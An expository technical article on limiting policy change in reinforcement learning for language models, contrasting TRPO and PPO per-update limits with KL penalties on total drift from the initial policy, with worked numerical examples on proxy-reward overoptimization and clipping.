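# Limits on each update and limits on total drift from the initial policy in reinforcement learning

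## Policies, proxy rewards and where a reward has been checked

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its outputs, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. This last stage can change a model a great deal, so practitioners limit the change in two ways. A step limit, used in Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), restricts how far one update may move the model from the previous version. A total-distance penalty lowers the model's reward as it moves further from the version that existed before reinforcement learning began.

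Limits on each update and limits on total drift are easy to confuse because they share terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the penalty on total distance from the initial policy "a trust-region penalty", although TRPO's trust region limits each update.

### Policies, batches and updates

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a language model the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

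$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

Training runs in a loop. The current model generates a batch of answers, typically to some hundreds of prompts, and a reward assigns each answer a number. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens from better-than-expected answers more likely and tokens from worse ones less likely. Generating text is slow, so developers often reuse a batch. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Here, an update means all the changes to the policy between one batch and the next. The previous policy is the model that generated the batch, and the initial policy is the model before the first batch.

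### Proxy reward and true reward

What the designers want from an answer is its true reward. They can rarely compute it, so they train on a proxy reward instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish three sorts:

- A reward model is a neural network that predicts human preferences. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose one, and the network learns scores that reproduce their choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead in score means that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.
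- A rule compares the final answer with a known solution, and often checks the format as well.
- A judging model reads the answer, with written criteria and sometimes the correct solution, and returns a verdict.

Any of these can go wrong. A judging model may, for instance, give high marks to a wrong answer because of its formatting.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. To observe it, researchers need to measure the true reward very often, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which the researchers trained and tested smaller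 proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The design leaves out one source of error, since real annotators' labels may not reflect what people want.

An inaccurate proxy does not always cause the true reward to fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting answers with high proxy scores still raises the true reward, half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they saw mainly to the policy's answers moving away from those on which the proxy was fitted. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening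 its answers past the point where length helps. They expect this to explain their results but did not test it separately, though it is the usual reason for caring how far a policy has moved.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

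With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long. The initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives the long answer 0.9 and the short one 0.1. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, though practitioners often call it one.

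Penalties on total distance normally put the policy first and the initial policy second in the KL divergence. This order is convenient partly because the average is then taken over the policy's own answers, which training produces anyway. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes sampling an answer, computing its log-probability under both models, and subtracting. The order also determines which changes are penalized most. Raising one of two answers from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 1.61 nats, because the initial policy hardly ever gave that answer. Dropping one of two equally likely answers altogether gives only 0.69 nats, though the divergence would be infinite in the opposite order.

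Step limits often use that opposite order. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe PPO as containing an implicit penalty on the divergence of the previous policy from the new one. The order makes little difference for small moves. In the example, the divergence for a move from 0.5 to 0.6 is 0.0201 nats in one order and 0.0204 in the other.

Some of the theory uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0.4 for the move from 0.5 to 0.9.

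With real answers one must also ask whether a figure refers to a token or to the whole output. At each position the two models have two distributions over the next token, and the divergence between those is the per-token KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the relation between the two: the whole-output KL is the expected sum of the per-token values along answers that the policy generates,

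$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{output}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. An average of 0.002 nats per token looks negligible, yet over a thousand tokens it comes to 2 nats. For the same reason a rule that acts on tokens may fail to control the output. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a common fix, which ignores the training signal from tokens whose probabilities have shifted too much, and points out that the two policies remain exactly as far apart as before.

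The distinction affects training as well as measurement. Many implementations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, apply the reward model's score at the end of the answer but a KL penalty at each token. Designers then have to choose which of these penalties count against a given token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two options. The gradient of the whole-output KL weights a token by the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, while the per-token version uses only the token's own log-ratio. The per-token version therefore doesn't penalize an early word for leading to later text that the initial policy would seldom produce.

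### The validated region

The length example depends on where people checked the proxy. The validated region consists of the kinds of output on which someone has compared the proxy reward with the true reward. The idea goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI. The paper gives several reasons for its KL penalty, including keeping the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model.

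No sharp border surrounds this region, but theory can put a ceiling on how fast reliability falls off. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider rewards between 0 and 1. They start from the reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied its training answers. The average error on the policy's answers cannot exceed that figure multiplied by a coverage coefficient. If the prompts stay the same, the coefficient is

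$$C = \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}}$$

averaged over prompts under the root, where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of the training answers. When the two distributions match, $C$ is 1. When an answer rises from 0.01 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, $C$ is about 5, and a typical error of 0.1 on familiar answers allows an average error of up to 0.5 on the new mix. The actual error may be much smaller. Nor can developers usually compute the bound, because preference labels do not reveal the reward model's error against the true reward.

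Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove the problem. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly learns the closest fit for the answers it is trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even with unlimited data from the initial policy, this is generally not the closest fit for a later policy's answers. In a simplified model by Aouad and colleagues, the greatest improvement in true reward that the data can support stops growing once the KL divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In that model, ten times as many labels extend the useful KL divergence by only a little over 2 nats.

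The comparisons usually come from the initial policy or something close to it, since that is the model available when labelling begins. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed reference policy and formed up to 300,000 pairs from them. Distance from the initial policy therefore serves as a rough stand-in for distance from the checked outputs. The two distances can differ when annotators also see outputs from other sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also showed them summaries from the current policy, human writers and various baseline systems. KL divergence is also a crude measure of distance. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase it without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and increase it only slightly.

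### One training run, two distances

Ziegler and colleagues' experiments show how the two reference points diverge. In the version of their summarization task that used only data collected in advance, annotators chose the best of four summaries sampled from the original model, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the policy with PPO on 2 million prompt–answer pairs. They used batches of 512 and made four passes over each batch, for about 3,900 updates in total.

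PPO's step limit compares the policy with the previous policy, while the KL penalty compares it with the initial policy. For the first batch, the previous and initial policies are the same model. After each update, the updated model generates the next batch and becomes the new previous policy. By the 3,000th batch, the previous policy has been through 2,999 updates, but the initial policy is still the model that started the run, and the reward model is still based on comparisons of that model's summaries.

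In the two-answer example, if four updates raise the probability of the long answer from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9, the fourth update moves the policy 0.037 nats from the previous policy. The policy is then 0.368 nats from the initial one, ten times as far.

The same thing happens with image generators. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes an "old" model that changes with each iteration and drifts away from the pretrained one, increasing the risk that training exploits the reward model's weaknesses. The paper's remedy includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the pretrained model.

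Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a penalty on distance from the initial policy, and they observed that PPO's limit on each update made that distance grow much more slowly. But over thousands of updates, the policy can still move a long way. This raises the question of whether limiting each update also limits where the policy ends up, and whether it keeps the policy among outputs on which anyone has checked the reward.

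## What TRPO's limit on a single update guarantees

Researchers developed step limits for problems such as simulated walking and video games, where each action affects which situation, or state, comes next. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

### Estimating a new policy from old samples

An optimizer has to predict how well a changed policy would do, using only samples from the previous policy. It bases this prediction on the advantage of each action, which is the total reward expected after taking the action in a given state, minus the total expected when the policy chooses its action as usual (Lehmann, 2024, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

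Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), who introduced TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\pi$ is the previous policy and $\pi'$ a candidate for the next one, then

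$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

where $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage and $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the candidate, discounted in the same way.

The difficulty lies in $\rho_{\pi'}$, because only the candidate's own samples reveal which states it visits. Schulman and colleagues therefore use the previous policy's visits instead:

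$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

The surrogate objective $L$ has the same value and gradient as $J$ at the previous policy, so a sufficiently small step that raises $L$ also raises $J$. The gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

Suppose a language model opens 1% of its answers with a table, and a candidate policy would open half of them that way. A batch of 512 answers contains about five with tables, so the advantage of opening with a table is estimated from those five and from how the previous policy continued them. The surrogate also gives the text after a table 1% of the weight, although the candidate would write such text in half its answers. If the candidate opened 1.1% of answers with tables, neither problem would matter much. *Safe Policy Iteration* makes the general point that one policy's values are a good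 guide to another's performance when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, derived how large a policy update can be while still guaranteeing improvement. Policy iteration, the standard method at the time, estimates the value of every action in every state, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in each. This never makes the policy worse if the values are exact, but if they are off by up to $\varepsilon$, performance can fall by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

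Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. If $\pi^{*}$ is the policy that picks the best-looking actions, the new policy is the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi^{*}(a \mid s)$$

The predicted gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the possible error from visiting different states grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The gain therefore exceeds the possible error when $\alpha$ is small enough, provided that $\pi^{*}$ chooses better actions on average in the states that the previous policy visits, even if not in every state.

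Kakade and Langford also calculated a safe value for $\alpha$, the probability that the mixture follows the new policy $\pi^{*}$. They scale total reward so that it lies between 0 and the largest single reward $R$. If the average advantage of $\pi^{*}$ is $\mathbb{A}$, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the mixture follows the new policy for one choice in 4,000, and performance rises by at least 0.00125.

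Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because each update adds another network to store and run. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of the method yet keeps the guarantee at every step when values and policies are approximated.

### The improvement bound

Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies by replacing the mixing weight with a distance. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Their theorem is

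$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The square comes from an argument in which both policies use the same random numbers, which can be used so that the policies choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at every step. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they disagree. It is inaccurate only when they disagree again in a state that the first disagreement led to, and the chance of two disagreements is of order $\alpha^2$.

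Since the square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, the same bound holds with KL:

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi \parallel \pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where the maximum is again over states. An algorithm can now choose the policy that maximizes the right-hand side. Keeping the previous policy would make the right-hand side equal to $J(\pi)$, because the surrogate would then be exact and the divergence zero. The maximum is therefore at least $J(\pi)$, and so is the new policy's performance. Repeating the procedure gives a sequence of policies in which none is worse than the one before, as long as the advantages are exact.

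The guarantee subtracts a large penalty. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments, $C = 4 \times 0.99\,\varepsilon/0.01^2 = 39{,}600\,\varepsilon$. Their experiments allowed an average divergence of 0.01 nats per update, and an update that uses the whole allowance has a penalty of at least $396\varepsilon$. A lemma in the same paper limits the gain in the surrogate to $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is at most $20\varepsilon$ when the divergence is 0.01 in every state. In that case the penalty is about twenty times the largest possible gain, so the theorem cannot certify that the update improves the policy.

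The total variation version can guarantee improvement only if $\alpha$ is below $1/198$, or about 0.005. In a state with two equally likely actions, that lets the probability of one action rise from 0.5 to about 0.505, while a KL divergence of 0.01 nats lets it rise to about 0.57.

The problem is worse for language models, because developers usually don't discount the reward for an answer, and the constant is infinite at $\gamma = 1$. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a permitted radius of $(1-\gamma)/8\gamma$ for a version of TRPO based on total variation. This radius is about 0.0013 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and zero at $\gamma = 1$, so without discounting no change to the policy is permitted.

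*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds for answers of finite length, which avoid the infinity by using the number of tokens in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The classical bound is still very loose for long answers. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* calculates that for 4,096 tokens, with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each, it allows an error of 1,677 when the highest possible reward is 1. Both papers derive tighter bounds, but *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still uses the original one as the starting point for training models that act over many steps.

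### The algorithm that people run

Schulman and colleagues knew that the theoretical penalty would make steps far too small, so they replaced it with a constraint:

$$\text{maximize } L_\pi(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \parallel \pi'(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta$$

The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, and the designer chooses its radius $\delta$. The constraint limits the average divergence over the states visited by the previous policy, because checking the maximum over all states is impractical. A policy can therefore change a great deal in a rarely visited state and still satisfy the constraint.

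TRPO solves this problem approximately, in three stages:

1. It computes the gradient $g$ of the surrogate, and a matrix $F$ that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. This is the Fisher information matrix.
2. It finds the direction $d = F^{-1}g$ and moves along it by $\sqrt{2\delta/d^{\top}Fd}$, which would use up exactly $\delta$ if the divergence were a quadratic function of the parameters.
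3. It checks the actual divergence and the actual surrogate value on the batch, and shortens the step until the divergence is within $\delta$ and the surrogate has improved. This is the line search.

The direction in the second stage is the natural gradient, which Kakade introduced to reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, while an ordinary gradient measures it by how much the parameters change.

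For example, let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability of one of two actions to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With an allowance of 0.01 nats, the formula in the second stage changes $\theta$ by 0.28 when the probability is 0.5 and by 1.42 when it is 0.99, because changing $\theta$ affects the probabilities much less near 0.99. TRPO needs the line search because a step from this formula can exceed the allowance. If the larger step lowers the probability, it falls from 0.99 to 0.96, and the true divergence is 0.017 nats. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

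For a network with many parameters, $F$ is too large to store, so TRPO finds $d$ with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by $F$ without forming the matrix. Ten repetitions were enough in the experiments.

These changes leave a weaker guarantee. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses the average divergence, as the earlier note *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) also did. They consider an exact solution of the constrained problem, with the new policy placed first in the KL divergence. The previous policy always satisfies the constraint, so the best candidate cannot have a lower surrogate value. The remaining danger is the surrogate's error, which gives

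$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. The right-hand side is negative, so the result limits how much an update can lose and does not promise a gain. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is $1{,}400\varepsilon'$. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, and the limit is informative only when $\varepsilon'$ is below about 0.07.

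The evidence that TRPO improves policies steadily is therefore mostly experimental. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, using networks of at most about 8,000 parameters and five runs per method. Performance usually rose from update to update. They could limit the maximum divergence only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task, where the results were similar to those from limiting the average divergence but learning was somewhat slower.

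### Constraining or penalizing the update

The theory penalizes divergence from the previous policy, while TRPO constrains it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that TRPO uses a constraint because no single penalty coefficient works well across different problems, or even throughout one run. Schulman and colleagues' experiments support this. They compared TRPO with natural-gradient updates that used a fixed penalty coefficient and the best of several step sizes. With the fixed penalty, cart-pole and the swimmer did well, but the hopper and the walker never learned to move forward. TRPO solved all four problems.

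The two kinds of update also respond differently to noise. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, studied a choice between two actions with different average rewards. In each phase, the algorithm samples actions from the policy, estimates the difference in average reward from the noisy results, and updates the policy.

A constrained update moves as far as the constraint allows towards whichever action looked better in the latest phase, however slight the evidence. Even if a policy always chose the better action, one misleading phase, in which the worse action looked better, would reduce the probability of choosing it to $e^{-\delta}$, or about 90% if $\delta$ is 0.1. With 20 choices per phase, reward noise of standard deviation 1 and a true difference of 0.5 between the actions' mean rewards, at least 13% of phases are misleading.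 These setbacks continue throughout the run, so the total reward lost grows in proportion to its length.

A penalized update moves further when the estimated difference is larger. Its effect is to add up the estimates from all phases so far:

$$\pi_{k+1}(\text{better action}) = \frac{e^{S_k}}{1+e^{S_k}}, \qquad S_k = c \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat\Delta_i$$

where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated difference in phase $i$ and $c$ sets the step size. One misleading phase subtracts a little from a large sum, and the policy converges on the better action.

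Results were less clear-cut in Lazić and colleagues' control tasks. On a balancing task, every method scored close to the maximum. The constrained method oscillated more when the policy was a simple log-linear function, but tended to do better when the policy was a neural network. On two harder tasks, it found good policies but took longer to settle. They tuned the penalty separately for each task, so their results do not contradict the complaint that fixed coefficients transfer badly between tasks.

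Some later methods use a penalty, and others keep the constraint. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a penalty and steadily shrinks the step size over the run. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that penalized updates of this kind are approximately natural-gradient steps, so for small updates the choice between a penalty and a constraint affects the length of a step more than its direction. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) keeps the constraint but adjusts its radius. TRPO's line search checks only the surrogate, whereas this method compares the gain predicted by the surrogate with the gain in estimated performance, and rejects the update if the estimated gain is too far below the predicted one.

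### Which reward improves, and compared with what

In all these results, $J$ is the expected total training reward. The proofs require this reward to be bounded but assume nothing about its source. If it comes from a reward model, the theorem guarantees improvement according to that model.

In the earlier example of a short and a long answer with equal probabilities, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one, and the true reward is the opposite. Treat the whole answer as a single action. The surrogate is then exact, because the policy does not influence the prompt, and the guarantee holds without any penalty. A TRPO update with $\delta = 0.01$ raises the probability of the long answer to 0.57, so the expected proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.57 while the expected true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.43. More accurate advantages or a better solution to the constrained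 problem would not help, because the update already raised the proxy reward by exactly the predicted amount.

The step limit slows the damage. Achiam and colleagues' bounds hold for any reward function, so they also limit how far the true reward can fall in one update. A developer who measured the true reward after each update could stop early. Without these measurements, the next update starts from 0.57 and may go further in the same direction.

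The theorem compares each policy only with the previous one. Applied to every update in turn, it guarantees that the final policy earns at least as much proxy reward as the initial one, but it does not limit the distance between the two policies.

Schulman and colleagues distinguish TRPO from a method by Levine and Abbeel (2014), which uses a KL constraint to discourage the policy from entering regions where an estimated model of the robot's physics is invalid. TRPO has no such model and uses its constraint to keep the surrogate accurate. A reward model can also be invalid in some regions, but TRPO's constraint is not defined in terms of the outputs on which anyone checked the reward model.

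Achiam and colleagues' robots had to keep a cost, separate from the reward, below a set limit. Their algorithm estimated this cost from every batch and added it to the update as a second constraint, while the KL constraint limited how far the cost could exceed its limit in one update. Using the same method to protect against a faulty proxy would require a separate measure of what the proxy misses, taken on the current policy's outputs.

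## What PPO's clipping limits and what it leaves free

TRPO needs the Fisher matrix, the conjugate gradient method and a line search to keep each update inside its trust region. PPO drops all three and instead changes the surrogate objective so that an ordinary gradient-based optimizer can maximize it. This simplicity helped make PPO the standard choice for language models. A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and uses each answer's reward minus the group's average as its advantage, but it clips in the same way.

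### The clipped objective

PPO works with the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the previous policy:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio is 1 at the start of an update and changes as the optimizer takes gradient steps on the batch. Multiplying each sampled token's advantage $A_t$ by its ratio and averaging gives an estimate of TRPO's surrogate. PPO instead maximizes

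$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* suggests $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The effect on a token depends on the sign of its advantage and on its ratio:

| Advantage | Ratio | Objective for the token | Effect of its gradient |
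|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.2 or below | $r_t A_t$ | Raises the token's probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | $1.2 A_t$ | None |
| Negative | 0.8 or above | $r_t A_t$ | Lowers the token's probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | $0.8 A_t$ | None |

A token with a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage therefore adds more to the objective as its probability rises to 0.6, but its contribution stays the same beyond that.

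Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose updates for other tokens have pushed the ratio of a token with a positive advantage down to 0.7. The unclipped term, $0.7A_t$, is smaller than the clipped one, $0.8A_t$, so the token keeps its gradient and its probability can recover. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested PPO without the minimum on simulated robots, and it failed on every task.

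A token with a negative advantage and a very high ratio also keeps its gradient, which grows with the ratio and can dominate the batch. Some developers add dual clipping, which makes the objective constant beyond a second limit. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this limit at a ratio of 3. Beyond the limit, however, the objective no longer pushes the token back towards its old probability.

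Because of the minimum, the clipped objective never exceeds the surrogate, and the PPO paper calls it a pessimistic bound. It bounds the surrogate, not the total reward the new policy will earn. TRPO's improvement theorem does not carry over to it.

In practice, the edge of the clipping range acts somewhat like a target. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how PPO's loss pushes a token's ratio from 1 towards $1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or towards $1-\epsilon$ when it is negative, and has no gradient once the ratio gets there.

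Clipping did best in the original experiments. The PPO paper compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy and 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty, which doubled or halved its coefficient when an update's divergence was too far from a target. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because training on one task left the policy much worse than random.

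### Why ratios leave the range

When clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, the token's probability can still change, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters. Suppose answers to several prompts score higher when they open with a table. If the ratio for one of these openings has passed 1.2, the gradients from the others can still raise it. Momentum can also raise it, because the optimizer keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier steps.

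Wang and colleagues prove that if a ratio is already beyond the limit and the gradient of the whole batch pushes it outwards, a small enough step moves it further out. They checked a million samples from their benchmark tasks and found this condition in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With a clipping range of 0.2, over 30% of ratios were outside the range at the end of updates on three tasks. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on nearly all tasks.

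Even when a sampled token's ratio stays inside the clipping range, the probabilities of other tokens can change greatly. For example, three possible tokens might have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 under the previous policy, with only the first appearing in the batch. The current policy could leave that token at 0.5, cut the second to one in a million and give the difference to the third. The sampled token's ratio would still be exactly 1, but the KL divergence of the previous policy from the current one would be 2.93 nats. Wang and colleagues prove that this divergence has no upper limit when there are at least three actions. This matters especially for language models, because a long context seldom occurs twice in a batch and the ratio covers only one token out of a large vocabulary.

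Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO, a standard implementation of PPO, and a minimal PPO with only the core algorithm. The largest probability ratios went outside the clipping range under all three methods, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the limit of 0.07 that they set for TRPO. Wang and colleagues found that the maximum divergence over states grew during training. The two results are compatible because the policy changes modestly in a typical state and a great deal in a few.

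The mean divergence also differed between the two versions of PPO, although their clipping was identical. It rose throughout training in the minimal version, but in the standard version it peaked halfway through and then fell. The standard version has nine additions that the PPO paper hardly describes, including a learning rate that shrinks over the run. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the size of an update depends heavily on how the optimizer maximizes the objective.

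Researchers disagree about how much clipping itself contributes. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.6 or removed clipping, the policies fluctuated wildly and failed on all their tasks. Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without clipping, but searched for the best combination of the other implementation details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that their version performed as well as the full algorithm. The most likely explanation is that clipping does restrict updates, but a well-tuned optimizer can achieve much of the same effect.

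Wang and colleagues' remedy, Truly PPO, applies a KL penalty once the divergence in a state passes a threshold, so the objective pulls the policy back instead of going flat. On a walking task, Truly PPO reached the target score after 244,000 time steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO, and its average reward late in training was about 25% higher. On a simpler swimming task, its final reward was slightly lower than PPO's.

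These weaknesses have been known for years, and developers still use clipping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises monitoring the approximate KL divergence as well, because a destructive change can happen even with clipping. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) cites growing evidence that PPO may leave its intended trust region.

### Common tokens and rare tokens

Limiting the ratio limits the relative change in a token's probability, which *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) contrasts with limiting the absolute change. With a range of 0.2, a token's probability can change by up to a fifth of its previous value before clipping applies. In absolute terms, this allows a large change for a common token and almost none for a rare one.

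Suppose a token with a negative advantage falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, which is inside the clipping range, so its gradient still pushes it down. Suppose another token, with a positive advantage, rises from 0.001 to 0.003. Its ratio is 3, and its own gradient disappeared when its probability passed 0.0012, a ratio of 1.2. The common token's probability fell by 0.19, which is 95 times the rare token's increase. If all other tokens are treated as a single alternative, the KL divergence is 0.181 nats for the common token's change and 0.0009 nats for the rare token's, so the first is 200 times as large.

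The upper limit has no effect on tokens that are already very likely. *DCPO* (2025) points out that a token whose probability starts above about 0.83 can reach a probability of 1 without its ratio passing 1.2.

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and listed the tokens that were clipped most often at one point in the run. Many were numbers, mathematical symbols and words that organize an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". They argue that blocking updates on these tokens slows learning.

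They tested the idea on a smaller Qwen model by turning off clipping for any token whose probability was below 0.1 when it was sampled. The training reward rose considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens helped little. Removing only the lower limit gave a fast start, but performance later dropped as the model's choices became too similar. Removing both limits worked best.

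### Limiting the divergence directly

Qi and colleagues propose a replacement called Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). Their starting point is that the total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions is half the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over tokens from the previous policy. PPO checks this quantity for the one token that it happened to sample, which gives a very noisy estimate. DPPO estimates the distance between the distributions and uses that to decide whether a token keeps its gradient:

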